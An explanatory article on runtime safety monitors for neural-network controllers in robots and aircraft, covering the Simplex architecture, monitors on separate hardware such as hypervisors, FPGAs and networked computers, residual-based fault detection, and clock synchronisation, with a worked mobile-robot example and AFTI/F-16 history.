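# Runtime safety monitors on separate hardware for learned controllers

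## What an independent safety monitor does and what it needs

A runtime safety monitor is a program that checks a control system while it operates and triggers a safe response when something goes wrong. Engineers have built such monitors for aircraft, spacecraft, road vehicles and factory equipment. Monitors now have a new use with neural networks, because a network can control a machine very well even when no one can show that it always will.

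A control system runs in a loop, often many times a second. Sensors measure the state of a physical system, a controller computes a command from the measurements, and actuators such as motors, valves or brakes carry it out. The sensors then measure how the system responds. Control engineers call the physical system the plant, and here the word also covers the sensors and actuators. A learned controller is a trained model, usually a neural network, that chooses the commands in place of a conventional controller's formula, which is short enough to write on a page and analyse.

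### Why verification beforehand falls short

Researchers have worked for years on proving neural networks safe before they are switched on, but Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) still call neural network verification "an open problem" in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each task in this annual competition gives a verification tool a network, a property and a time limit. The tool has to prove the property or find an input that violates it. The properties concern the network's outputs over a stated range of inputs, for example that an image classifier keeps its answer when someone adds a little noise to the picture.

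A controller is harder to verify because each command changes the state of the plant, and so changes the network's next input. A proof therefore has to follow network and plant together over time. Kaulen and colleagues call this closed-loop verification, and their competition does not test it. Someone also has to specify the property to be proved, and "do not hit a person" is hard to express as a condition on pixel values. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) names both obstacles, scale and specification, and concludes that complete verification of realistic learned systems "remains out of reach".

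Testing does not fill the gap either, at least for the most safety-critical systems. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) cite the commercial aviation standard, which requires strict evidence about any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would need about 114,000 years of continuous flight to log that many hours even once. If the network were then retrained, those hours might no longer count as evidence.

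### The Simplex arrangement

Simplex is a three-part design that leaves the complicated controller unverified. This untrusted controller commands the plant in normal operation. A monitor checks the plant's state and, where possible, the command about to take effect. When the monitor raises an alarm, a fallback takes command, a transfer called the handover. The fallback is a simple, well-understood controller or just a stopping action. Researchers also call the fallback the baseline, backup or safe controller, and the untrusted controller the advanced, primary or high-performance controller.

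The fallback only has to keep the system safe, not do the untrusted controller's job. Zheng and colleagues give emergency braking, a safe hover and driving at restricted speed as examples. A delivery robot could stop in a corridor, which would keep it from hitting anything even though it would make no deliveries while stopped.

The design predates the current interest in neural networks. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory manager who refused a proven process improvement because the last change to the control code had taken the whole process down. Running copies of the program on several computers and taking a majority vote did not help with upgrades. The old copies outvoted the improvement if engineers upgraded only a minority of the computers, and the system failed if they upgraded a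 majority and the new code had a bug. Sha and colleagues proposed letting the computers run different programs and judging each program by its effect on the plant. They sorted the plant's states into operational states, mishap states that bring damage or injury, and hazardous states in between.

They also built two demonstrations. In one, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the running control software and could insert any bug they liked. In the other, three computers shared the job, and no error on the computer being modified could degrade the control, even if someone with full administrator rights on that computer caused it deliberately. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a vapour deposition process in semiconductor manufacturing. Later histories tend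 to credit Seto and Sha with the idea. One of them, *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), credits Phan and colleagues with extending it to neural controllers.

Only the monitor and the fallback need to be verified. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains why with the example of a slow sorting program that has been proved correct and a fast one that has not. The fast program runs first and is restricted so that it can only rearrange the items, not add, delete or change any. A small checker then goes through the output once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program overruns its time limit, the slow program sorts the list. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, so the proof doesn't need to cover how that program works.

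Unlike with a sorting program's output, often nobody can tell whether a controller's command is correct. Sha argues that the monitor only needs to determine that the plant will still be in a state from which the fallback can keep it stable. The recoverable set consists of the states from which the fallback can keep the plant safe. Inside that set, the untrusted controller may issue any command. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety proof therefore gets no harder as the untrusted controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller.

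A safety monitor can protect an aircraft even if nobody has verified the aircraft's controller. In a May 2016 incident that Hobbs and colleagues recount, the untrusted controller was a human. A student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A collision-avoidance system called Auto GCAS predicted that the aircraft would hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

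However, the guarantee holds only if the components it depends on are correct. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) point out that many designs assume a correct fallback and lose every safety guarantee if that assumption is false. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative to verifying the fallback in advance, in which the monitor simulates the fallback from the current state during operation and keeps the last trajectory found to be safe. The simulation and the model it uses must then be shown to be correct instead.

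Sha also requires that faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt the monitor or the fallback, and that both run on time. If the monitor shares a processor and memory with the learned controller, designers must add protection against such faults and delays, and a second computer is the simplest way to provide it.

### A robot with fixed numbers

In a hypothetical example, a mobile robot drives at up to 2 m/s. A learned controller on one computer sends an acceleration command between −2 and +2 m/s² every 20 ms. A monitor on a second computer uses Ethernet to receive the wheel speed, the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a copy of each command. Sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s for speed and 0.02 m for distance. The fallback brakes at 2 m/s² until the robot stops.

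From top speed the fallback needs one second and one metre to stop. A robot moving at speed *v* needs *v*²/(2 × 2), or *v*²/4, metres, so for a stationary obstacle straight ahead the recoverable set is every state in which the obstacle is at least *v*²/4 metres away. At 1 m/s that is 25 cm. Hobbs and colleagues work through the same geometry for a car and a wall, and they stress that a collision can become certain before the car touches anything. The robot is in that position when it is 90 cm from a wall and heading straight for it at 2 m/s. These figures assume that braking starts at once. In practice there is always a delay, and the distance the robot covers during it adds to the distance it needs to stop.

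In one 20 ms period the robot moves at most 4 cm and changes its speed by at most 0.04 m/s. That speed change is only twice the sensor's standard deviation, and the effect of a half-strength command can't be distinguished from sensor noise. The monitor can therefore rarely tell from one reading whether the robot obeyed a command.

### Residuals, faults and alarms

A fault is any departure of a component from the behaviour its designers require. The component may be a computer, a sensor, a motor, a cable or a program. A learned controller that commands acceleration towards a wall has a fault in this sense, even if the hardware works perfectly.

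Monitors detect many faults through residuals. A residual is the difference between what a sensor measured and what a model predicted for the same instant. If a robot moving at 1.50 m/s is commanded to accelerate at 1 m/s², its speed should be 1.52 m/s after 20 ms. If the sensor reads 1.46 m/s instead, the residual is −0.06 m/s, which may mean a weak motor, a slipping wheel, a bad sensor or random noise.

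The monitor turns residuals into a test statistic, in the simplest case the size of the latest residual, and raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds a threshold. A false alarm is an alarm with no fault present, a missed detection is a fault that never raises an alarm, and the detection delay is the time from the start of a fault to the alarm. For a given test, lowering the threshold catches faults sooner but produces more false alarms.

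Setting the threshold low enough to cause needless stops can make a monitor less useful, because people may switch it off. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot thought that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off and lose its protection. The robot's monitor makes 180,000 comparisons an hour, so even a very small chance of error in each one adds up. A lower threshold makes sense for a machine such as a lift door, where catching a passenger is far worse than reopening for no reason.

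Published detection delays are not always measured from when the fault occurs. Sha and colleagues proved that their group of three computers would remove a misbehaving leader within two of the group's longest sampling periods, which would be 40 ms on a 20 ms cycle. But that limit counts from when the violation becomes detectable, and a slowly drifting sensor can be wrong for a long time before then.

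### What can go wrong

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) applied the Simplex architecture to neural networks controlling a pendulum and a small rover. They list several problems with learned controllers. Inputs in the field differ from the training data. Attackers can craft small disturbances that make a network produce wrong outputs with high confidence. The large operating systems and software libraries that networks need are also open to attack. Graphics processors shorten the average computing time but make individual delays vary widely. Learned controllers can also fail in the ordinary ways that any machine can.

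| Failure | On the robot | What the monitor can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Computer fault | The learned controller's computer crashes, or a memory error garbles a command | Commands stop, or a value lies outside ±2 m/s² |
| Sensor fault | The speed reading sticks at 1.2 m/s while the robot accelerates | Speed no longer follows the commands or agrees with the change in distance |
| Actuator fault | The brakes deliver half the deceleration commanded | Speed falls more slowly than the model predicts |
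| Unsafe command | Full acceleration at 1.8 m/s with a wall 90 cm ahead | The robot is about to leave the recoverable set |
| Unfamiliar input | A glass door, absent from the training data, stands in the way | The command does not fit the measured distance; nothing, if the distance sensor misses the glass too |
| Late or missing output | A command arrives 50 ms late or not at all | A gap in the stream of commands |

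Residuals alone would miss some of these. The robot carries out the unsafe command exactly as the model predicts, so the residual stays near zero until the robot reaches the wall. Two such commands, 40 ms in total, are enough to take the robot out of its recoverable set. A monitor therefore needs to check the plant's state against the recoverable set as well as measurements against predictions. A silent computer calls for a simpler check, such as the "heartbeat" signals mentioned by Hobbs and colleagues, whose absence reveals a dead component. They also mention range checks on incoming data. The monitor's own inputs need such checks too, because a failed navigation sensor must not lead Auto GCAS to roll a fighter upside down and pull it into the ground.

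Actuator faults are harder to handle because they can disable the fallback along with the plant. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that Simplex handles software failures well but may not function correctly once a physical failure has changed how the plant behaves. If the robot's brakes lose half their force, it needs two metres to stop from top speed instead of one, and a monitor still set for one metre will hand over too late for even a bug-free fallback to work.

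### The order of the work

Each step in building a monitor depends on the ones before it. Engineers first place the monitor on hardware that a failure of the learned controller's computer cannot affect. They then synchronise the clocks of the two machines, since a residual compares a predicted and a measured value for the same instant. At top speed the robot moves 4 cm in 20 ms, so a clock error of that size produces a position error twice the standard deviation of the distance sensor. Next they buffer the incoming data, because messages can arrive late or in the wrong order. They then predict what the sensors should read and test the residuals against a threshold. They set the monitor to hand over to the fallback while the robot can still stop. Finally, they validate the monitor by causing faults on purpose, because a monitor that has never raised an alarm may be unable to detect them.

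## Placing the monitor on separate hardware

A monitor can run on the learned controller's own computer, on a chip beside it, or on a server in another city. The further apart the two are, the fewer failures can disable both, but the longer their messages take. A single event that disables several components is called a common-cause failure, and if one disables both the controller and its monitor, the monitor gives no protection.

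A monitor on separate hardware is useful only if it can stop the robot without relying on the controller and its speed readings don't pass through the controller's computer.

### Acting and measuring without the controller

The monitor must be able to act without relying on the controller. If a robot's monitor can only send a stop request to the learned controller's computer, and that computer has crashed, nothing reads the request and the motors may keep carrying out the last command they received. In a car's electronic throttle, a monitoring chip can have one wire that resets the main processor and another that closes the throttle, and neither depends on the main processor's software. The main processor should also be unable to switch the monitor off, even through a bug.

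In *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems*, Schwenger (2020) argues that a monitor should not influence normal operation until it detects a violation. The monitor must therefore receive data without disturbing the system, but its alarm must be able to interfere with the system. In his account, the alarm goes to the controller, which then has to react, for example by handing over to a fallback. That works if the part that reacts is reliable. If the whole computer might be faulty, the alarm should go straight to the motors or to a switch in front of them.

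The monitor's key measurements must not pass through the controller's computer either. If they do, one fault can produce both a wrong command and a false reading that makes the command look right. Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked industrial control equipment, was designed to do both. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) recounts how it drove motors at 1,410 Hz, then 2 Hz, then 1,604 Hz, when their normal range was 807 to 1,210 Hz. During this time, the operators' data showed everything working correctly. The same can happen by accident, for instance if one program hangs and another keeps forwarding the last stored speed.

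The monitor needs two key measurements, speed and distance, to decide whether the robot can still stop in time.

### Signal paths on the robot

The diagram shows one way to wire the robot so that the monitor can measure and act on its own. The motor drive is the electronic unit that turns a commanded acceleration into motor current.

```
MEASUREMENTS
speed and distance sensors --> Ethernet switch --> learned controller

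\--> monitor

COMMANDS
learned controller --> Ethernet switch --> motor drive --> motors
                                      \--> monitor

ENABLE WIRE
monitor --> motor drive
```

Both sensors send their readings directly to the network switch, which delivers a copy to each computer, so the controller's computer cannot alter the monitor's copy. The controller's computer could still send messages that look like sensor readings, so the switch should accept such messages only from the sockets the sensors are plugged into. The monitor also receives the same command message as the motor drive, because a separate message from the controller to the monitor could differ from the one sent to the drive.

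The monitor sends a pulse along the enable wire in every 20 ms cycle. While the pulses arrive, the drive follows the learned controller's commands. If the pulses stop, the drive carries out the fallback and brakes. Because the fallback runs in the drive, the robot also stops if the monitor crashes or someone cuts the wire. A steady voltage would be less safe than a pulse, because a frozen computer can leave its output switched on.

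The drawback is that every monitor failure causes a needless stop. A delivery robot on a level floor can tolerate that, but an aircraft or a balancing machine cannot simply stop. Its fallback has to keep controlling the machine, so it needs a working processor and sensors of its own.

The controller and the monitor still share the switch, the sensors, the motor drive, the brakes and perhaps the battery. If the switch fails, the monitor receives no readings and should stop sending pulses. If the controller's computer floods the switch with traffic, readings may arrive late. A cable from each sensor directly to the monitor would prevent this. A flat battery could stop both computers and the drive together, so a robot with one battery needs a brake that a spring applies when the power fails.

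### What each location leaves in common

The table compares six places to run the monitor. A hypervisor is a program that divides one computer into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. A safety microcontroller is a small processor with built-in checks on its own operation. An FPGA is a chip with logic that engineers can configure for a particular task, so a monitor on an FPGA can be a circuit instead of a program.

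| Where the monitor runs | Power | Clock | Operating system | Delay added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another process on the same computer | Shared | Shared | Shared | Usually microseconds, with no firm limit on an ordinary operating system |
| A partition under a hypervisor | Shared | Usually shared | Separate, but both rely on the hypervisor | Microseconds |
| Safety microcontroller | Separate if it has its own supply | Separate | Separate, or none | Microseconds to about a millisecond |
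| FPGA | Separate if it has its own supply | Separate | None | About a microsecond over an internal connection |
| Networked computer | Separate if it has its own supply | Separate | Separate | From under a millisecond to tens of milliseconds |
| Remote server | Separate | Separate | Separate | Often tens of milliseconds, and the link can drop |

If the controller and monitor share a chip whose clock runs 10% slow, the controller issues its commands late, but the monitor measures a normal interval because it counts the same slow ticks. Giving the monitor its own clock exposes the error, but the two machines' time stamps then no longer agree automatically.

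The table omits sensors, software libraries and training data because the monitor and controller can share them however far apart their computers are. Two computers in different buildings will fail on the same input if they run the same buggy library. A monitor that uses a neural network to spot obstacles may miss the same glass door as the controller if both networks were trained on the same pictures. If their shared distance sensor misses the glass too, an ultrasonic sensor might still detect it, because glass reflects sound.

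Running the monitor as a separate process is the cheapest option. It protects the monitor if the controller's program crashes, but not if the whole computer does. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) point out in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* that even a formally verified monitor run this way can fail because of errors in the operating system, the middleware (the software that carries messages between programs) or the processor. A learned controller can also use so much memory or processor time that the monitor runs late.

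### Two partitions on one chip

A hypervisor can reserve processor cores, memory and devices for the monitor, so the controller cannot take them even if it crashes or demands too many resources. In their 2025 design, Nesti and colleagues used a hypervisor to split a single chip into two virtual machines. The first ran the neural network under Linux, and the second ran the monitor and the fallback. Only the second could access the motors and the sensors used for safety.

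Their first test used a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven rotating arm and must be balanced upright. The network's virtual machine had no direct access to devices in the control loop. It received the measured state through one channel and returned a command through another. The monitor checked the pendulum's state and whether the command was up to date. If Linux missed a deadline, the fallback could take over.

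The monitor's calculations took a few microseconds at most. The full loop, including the network's computation and the messages both ways, took between 289 and 3,976 µs over 10,000 samples. The control period was 4,000 µs, so the slowest sample left only 24 µs to spare. The 3,976 µs figure is the longest time measured, not a proven limit. A larger network would need a longer period or faster hardware.

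The second test used a four-wheeled rover in a corridor. The monitor had sole use of the LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and the neural network's side had the camera. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within the LiDAR's 100 ms cycle. They also doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The monitor's side limited the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course without a collision or an emergency stop.

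More than 99% of 64-byte messages made the round trip between the partitions in 10 µs or less. For the example robot, 10 µs is one two-thousandth of a control cycle, so the delay is not a reason to avoid a hypervisor.

Shared failures are a better reason to use separate hardware. Both virtual machines depended on one chip, its power supply and the hypervisor. On the rover, both also ran Ubuntu Linux and ROS 2, a widely used collection of robot software, although the monitor's copy of Linux had no Internet access and fewer services. A bug in ROS 2 could therefore affect both sides, and Nesti and colleagues mention that ROS 2 sometimes behaved unexpectedly. The neural network also received its distances from the monitor's LiDAR, so a wrong reading could cause errors in both. Their pendulum avoided some of this overlap because its monitor ran on a small real-time operating system, which is designed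 to finish tasks by fixed deadlines.

Nesti and colleagues chose one chip because separate computers duplicate hardware, which can be impractical where size, weight and power are limited. That is a fair argument for a small drone, but a corridor robot can usually carry a second small board, so it is harder to justify accepting the common-cause failures that remain with a single chip.

### The monitor and fallback on an FPGA

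Early Simplex designs ran the untrusted controller, the monitor and the fallback as programs on one computer. Bak and colleagues moved the monitor's decision logic and the fallback to an FPGA and called the result System-Level Simplex. Both keep running if the operating system crashes or the main processor has a fault. The design withstood faults deliberately introduced into the controller and operating system of an inverted pendulum. They also applied it to a cardiac pacemaker, where the fallback cannot be a complete stop.

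Putting the monitor's logic in a circuit means it doesn't run on an operating system, but the circuit can still contain design errors. Bak and colleagues generated the hardware code automatically from a system description that software had checked for consistency. In a thesis the same year, *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, Bak (2009) went further in an industrial case study, using model checking to help create and verify the decision logic before generating the circuit. Model checking searches all the states a design can reach for one that breaks a rule.

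Turning a monitor's specification into a working FPGA configuration takes more than 30 minutes, according to Schwenger, so he first tests the specification on recorded data with an ordinary program, which takes about 1.5 µs per event. Small chips also have little memory, and some simple-sounding rules can need an unlimited amount. For example, to check that every request receives an answer within one second, a monitor has to store the arrival time of each waiting request, and any number of requests may be waiting. Schwenger's specification language rejects such rules, so a monitor written in it cannot run out of memory during operation.

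### Watching execution time with S3A

Mohan and colleagues used the same division for security and added a check on the controller's timing. Their controller ran on an ordinary Linux computer and balanced a pendulum 50 times a second, the same rate as the example robot. The FPGA read the sensors and drove the motor, so the monitor had its own measurements and full authority over the motor. The computer could only read measurements from the FPGA's memory and write a proposed command back. The FPGA then sent the motor either that command or the fallback's.

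The timing check works because a simple control program takes almost the same time on every run. Mohan and colleagues timed 100,000 runs, and most took between 13,070 and 14,660 processor cycles, a band about 0.6 µs wide. The computer sent a message to the FPGA at the start and end of each run, and further messages while it was idle. If a message came too early or too late, the FPGA switched to the fallback. The FPGA could therefore detect extra code on the computer before that code had moved the pendulum.

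The abstract's claim that S3A can detect an intrusion "within 0.6 µs" refers to the smallest change in execution time that the researchers expect to catch. The detection delay given in the body of the paper is 5.7 µs, the longest the FPGA waits for the message that ends a run. The 0.6 µs figure is optimistic for some runs, because the FPGA accepts any time from 4.6 to 5.7 µs to allow for variation in the connection as well. A run that normally takes 4.8 µs could last 0.6 µs longer and still pass.

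They also measured how long detection takes when the FPGA checks only the pendulum's state. When they sent the motor its maximum voltage in the direction that would topple the pendulum fastest, detection took five control cycles, or 100 ms. Their results table lists 10,000 µs (10 ms), but this is probably an error, because 100 ms fits both the 20 ms cycle and their claim that timing checks are over four orders of magnitude faster.

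The method's weak point is that the timing messages come from the computer being monitored, so software that reproduced the expected timing would pass. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that signals could be forged, and for a related check they suggest letting the FPGA read the processor's instruction counter directly. The check on the pendulum's state does not have this weakness, because the FPGA takes those measurements itself. But that check only covers dangers that someone has written a rule for. Without a rule about motor speeds, it would have let Stuxnet's commands through.

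Timing checks this tight probably won't work for most learned controllers. Mohan and colleagues had to disable interrupts, reserve one processor core for the controller and turn off the core beside it. Even the small neural network on the Furuta pendulum had loop times that varied almost fourteenfold, and a band wide enough to accept that variation would let a lot of extra code run undetected. On the example robot, the useful timing check is whether a command arrives in each 20 ms cycle.

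Mohan and colleagues expected a finished product to use a trusted microcontroller where the fallback needs floating-point arithmetic, because FPGAs often have no dedicated circuits for it. The robot's monitor compares a distance with *v*²/4. A microcontroller is enough for this and is easier to program than an FPGA. The microcontroller's connection does not need to be fast, because an eight-byte message takes about 0.7 ms on a serial line running at 115,200 bits per second, and the robot moves at most 1.4 mm in that time.

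### Across a network

A computer elsewhere on the network can be far more powerful than any a robot carries, but designers must decide which work to send to it. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), who work for a robotics company, moved only the planning to such a computer and kept the safety check on the robot.

In one system, a learned model predicts the results of 16 possible robot actions and ranks them. A separate check then rejects any action that would break a fixed rule, such as one that leaves the robot too little room to stop. The check contains no learned parts, and a high ranking cannot override it. If no action passes, the robot stops. If the ranking arrives too late or the network fails, the robot chooses an action without the ranking, and the safety check still applies.

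| Measurement | Planning on the robot | Planning over a local network |
|---|---|---|
| Safety check, always on the robot | 14 ms | 14 ms |
| Median time for a planning decision | 590 ms | 165 ms |
| 99th percentile of that time | 870 ms | 310 ms |
| Network round trip, median and 99th percentile | None | 9 ms and 41 ms |
| Decisions that timed out after 300 ms | 0% | 0.4% |

Planning was more than three times as fast over the network because the remote computer had a much more powerful graphics processor. The timeout rate of 0.4% does not fit the other figures, because if 1% of decisions take 310 ms or longer, at least 1% should exceed the 300 ms limit. The true rate may be higher.

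Even a 0.4% timeout rate would be far too high for a safety check. If each timeout triggered a stop, the example robot, which runs 180,000 checks an hour, would stop 720 times an hour. The robot also keeps moving while it waits for a result. At 2 m/s it moves 2.8 cm during a 14 ms check, and adding a 41 ms round trip would increase that to 11 cm. A 9 ms round trip is slow for a short message on a wired local network, so a monitor that exchanges only a few bytes could have a shorter one, but it would still depend on the link.

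Zhong and colleagues measured these times on real hardware but tested the robot's behaviour only in simulation. In simulation, the fixed check reduced the share of runs with a collision from 18% to 4%, and adding the learned ranking reduced it to 3%. Most of the reduction thus came from the fixed check, which ran on the robot with the model that proposes actions. If the check and the model share a processor, this arrangement protects against network failures but not against a crash of that processor.

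The tests did not include a remote server. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip to a server 1,000 km away takes at least 10 ms, plus the time equipment needs to handle the message. A wireless robot may also lose its connection in a lift. A remote server is better suited to work that doesn't need a fast response, such as comparing braking distances across a fleet over several weeks to find worn brakes.

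### How many trusted sensors the monitor needs

Giving the monitor its own sensors adds expense and takes up space, so designers need to know how many are enough. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* addresses this question for a mobile phone network in which a learned controller manages the load on each cell. Some of the monitor's measurements come from handsets, which the operator does not control, and others come from counters inside the base stations, which handsets cannot write to. Signing or encrypting the handset data would not make it reliable, because a signature identifies the sender but does not show that the measurement is correct.

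If the monitor can work out the plant's state from the trusted measurements alone, any number of the other measurements can be false. Otherwise, it has to rely partly on the others, and only a limited number of those can be false.

The calculations used a model with six cells and six handset channels. With three trusted counters, the monitor could tolerate two false channels if any channel, including the counters, might be false. If only handset channels could be false, it could tolerate all six. Two counters could not determine the state alone, and with them the monitor could tolerate only one false channel in either case. A fourth counter brought no further gain, since the monitor could already tolerate all six handset channels being false.

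These results assume no measurement noise, and noise can change the answer. The example robot's state consists of its speed and its distance from the obstacle. Without noise, the distance sensor alone would be sufficient, because the speed is the rate at which the distance shrinks. But the sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 2 cm, so a speed calculated from two readings taken 20 ms apart has a standard deviation of about 1.4 m/s, which makes it useless for a robot whose top speed is 2 m/s. Averaging more readings would help, but the robot keeps moving in the meantime. The monitor therefore needs trusted readings of both speed and distance. With these, it can determine whether the robot still has room to stop, even if everything it receives from the controller's computer is wrong.

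## Putting the controller and the monitor on one clock

A monitor on separate hardware has its own clock, which never agrees exactly with the controller's. The difference matters because the measured and predicted values in a residual must belong to the same instant. Suppose the robot is accelerating at 2 m/s² and the monitor predicts a speed of 1.50 m/s. A perfect sensor that took its reading 10 ms earlier would have measured 1.48 m/s. The residual is then −0.02 m/s, even though the sensor, the motors and the model all work.

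### Why arrival times are not enough

Timestamping a reading when it arrives is the simplest method, but it introduces an error equal to the network delay. A message from the speed sensor might take 1 ms to cross an idle network switch and 15 ms when other traffic fills the queue. If the monitor timestamped the slow message on arrival, its predicted speed under full acceleration would be about 0.03 m/s higher than the measured speed. Subtracting the average delay removes the average error but leaves the jitter, the variation in delay from one message to the next.

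The sensor should therefore stamp each value with the time of sampling, because the time of sending is not always close enough. If a LiDAR takes 100 ms for one sweep, the robot can move 20 cm between the first distance measurement and the last, so each measurement needs its own time stamp.

A late message does much less harm if its time stamp is correct. *Stabilization of Systems with Asynchronous Sensors and Controllers* (Wakaiki, Okano and Hespanha, 2016) describes an estimator that takes a time-stamped measurement and uses a model of the plant to calculate its present state. If the model and the time stamp are both exact, the result equals the plant's true state despite the delay. If the sensor's clock is wrong, the calculation starts from the wrong moment. The paper shows how to design controllers that stay stable for any constant clock error within a given range, but a monitor's residual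 would still contain that error.

### Offset and drift

Clock offset is the difference between two clocks' readings at the same instant. If the controller's clock reads 12:00:00.003 when the monitor's reads 12:00:00.000, the offset is 3 ms. Drift is the rate at which the offset changes. Clocks drift because no two quartz crystals vibrate at exactly the same rate, and each crystal's rate changes with temperature.

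Engineers usually give clock drift in parts per million. Two clocks that drift apart by 20 parts per million move 20 µs further apart every second. The gap reaches 10 ms after 500 seconds and about 1.7 seconds after a day. Setting both clocks when the robot starts up therefore keeps them closely aligned for only a few minutes.

### Measuring the offset with two messages

One machine cannot simply ask another for the time, because the answer is out of date by an unknown amount when it arrives. The usual solution is to send a message each way and record four times:

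- *t1*: the monitor sends a request, by the monitor's clock
- *t2*: the controller's computer receives it, by its own clock
- *t3*: the controller's computer replies, by its own clock
- *t4*: the monitor receives the reply, by the monitor's clock

If the controller's clock is ahead by an offset *θ*, the request takes *d_out* and the reply takes *d_back*, then

```
t2 − t1 = θ + d_out
t3 − t4 = θ − d_back
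```

Adding the two lines and halving the result gives

```
((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) / 2 = θ + (d_out − d_back) / 2
```

The left-hand side is the estimated offset. If both messages take equally long, the last term is zero and the estimate is exact. Otherwise, the error is half the difference between the two delays. Deshpande, Vogel and colleagues (2026) also derive this result in *Improving Network Clock Synchronization by Marking Congestion*.

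Here are two exchanges on the robot, with the controller's clock 3 ms ahead in both. All times are in milliseconds.

| | Equal delays | Unequal delays |
|---|---|---|
| Delay out and back | 15 and 15 | 5 and 25 |
| *t1* | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| *t2* | 1,018 | 1,008 |
| *t3* | 1,019 | 1,009 |
| *t4* | 1,031 | 1,031 |
| Estimated offset | 3 | −7 |
| Error | 0 | −10 |

Whether the delays were equal can't be determined from either exchange alone, because the messages spent a total of 30 ms on the network in both. Neither delay can be negative, so the error cannot exceed half of that, or 15 ms. A short round trip therefore guarantees a small error, provided the devices record the four times correctly. Several synchronisation programs keep the exchanges with the shortest round trips for this reason. This removes much of the error caused by occasional queues, but not the error caused by a path that is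 always slower in one direction.

Repeated exchanges also reveal the drift. Han, Wang and Liwang (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Feature Alignment and Weighted Fusion in Collaborative Perception*, use this method for vehicles that share what their sensors detect. One vehicle sends two messages, and the other compares the interval between sending them with the interval between receiving them. If the sender's clock measures 10 seconds and the receiver's measures 10.0002 seconds, the clocks' rates differ by 20 parts per million. But 0.2 ms of jitter would produce the same result, so Han and colleagues combine many exchanges and track how uncertain the estimate remains.

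Synchronisation software normally adjusts one clock to match the other, but the monitor can instead subtract the estimated offset from each incoming time stamp without changing either clock. This helps safety, because a monitor that set its clock by the controller's would also copy that clock's faults.

### How a clock error becomes a residual

The error in a residual is roughly the signal's rate of change multiplied by the time error. A signal that doesn't change is unaffected, and a fast one suffers most. For a clock error of 10 ms on the robot:

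- At full acceleration, the speed changes by 2 m/s² × 0.010 s = 0.02 m/s.
- At top speed, the distance changes by 2 m/s × 0.010 s = 0.02 m.

A 20 mm distance error from the clock matters even though it is only one standard deviation of the sensor noise. Noise changes from reading to reading and averages out, while the clock error keeps the same sign. If the monitor averages 100 independent distance residuals, the noise shrinks from 20 mm to 2 mm, but the clock error stays at 20 mm. The sign also matters. If the distance sensor's time stamps are 10 ms too late, the robot is 20 mm closer to the wall than the monitor calculates.

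A clock error of 1 ms produces errors of 0.002 m/s and 2 mm, a tenth of the noise, so 1 ms is a reasonable target for this robot.

Thomas (1987) gives the same calculation for a fighter aircraft in *Subharmonic Aliasing and Its Effects on the AFTI/F-16 Digital Flight Control System*. The pilot's stick could command a change from 0 to 9 g in a tenth of a second, or 90 g per second. If two computers sampled the stick 5 ms apart, their readings could differ by 0.45 g, or 5% of the full range. The engineers chose to sample every 3.9 ms, which limits the difference to about 4%.

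### What happened on two NASA aircraft

The AFTI/F-16 was an experimental fighter with three identical, unsynchronised flight control computers. Mackall (1983), in *AFTI/F-16 Digital Flight Control System Experience*, explains that the designers left them unsynchronised to make them more independent and less vulnerable to lightning and electrical interference. The computers ran the same program at almost the same rate, but each could be at a different point in its cycle, a timing difference that engineers call "skew".

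Each computer compared the three sensor readings and averaged those that agreed. Because the computers sampled at different moments, their averages differed slightly. The control program multiplied these differences by large factors when it calculated commands for the control surfaces. Each computer also compared the three sets of commands and treated too large a difference as a failure of one computer, even though all three could be working perfectly.

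Engineers found some of these problems on the ground. They reduced the multiplying factors and allowed larger differences while a command was changing quickly. In a later ground test, vibration from the aircraft's gun still caused false failures, and the fix delayed the flights.

The problem continued in flight. Regenie, Chacon and Lock (1986), in *Experience With Synchronous and Asynchronous Digital Control Systems*, report nine failures in 177.2 flight hours, or about one every 20 hours. Each one interrupted the mission or forced the pilot to return and land. They attribute seven to skew. The computers switched between the flight program's many internal modes at slightly different times, so they briefly calculated their commands by different rules. They also describe two failures that nobody could reproduce and one that began in other electronics. These add up to ten failures, not nine,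 so they may have counted one twice.

Mackall's count, from 118 flights in 1982 and 1983, is higher. He lists 15 false failures, three of unknown cause and one real failure, a pushed-back pin in the wiring. None of the failures in the 1986 report forced the aircraft onto its backup system, but several limited what the pilots could do on later flights.

Widening the limits until the false failures stopped would have risked hiding real faults. According to Thomas, the limits were already abnormally high, at 15% of full scale for most sensors. In ground tests of the AFTI/F-16, an air data error too small to exceed the 15% limit could go undetected and still make a computer appear to fail.

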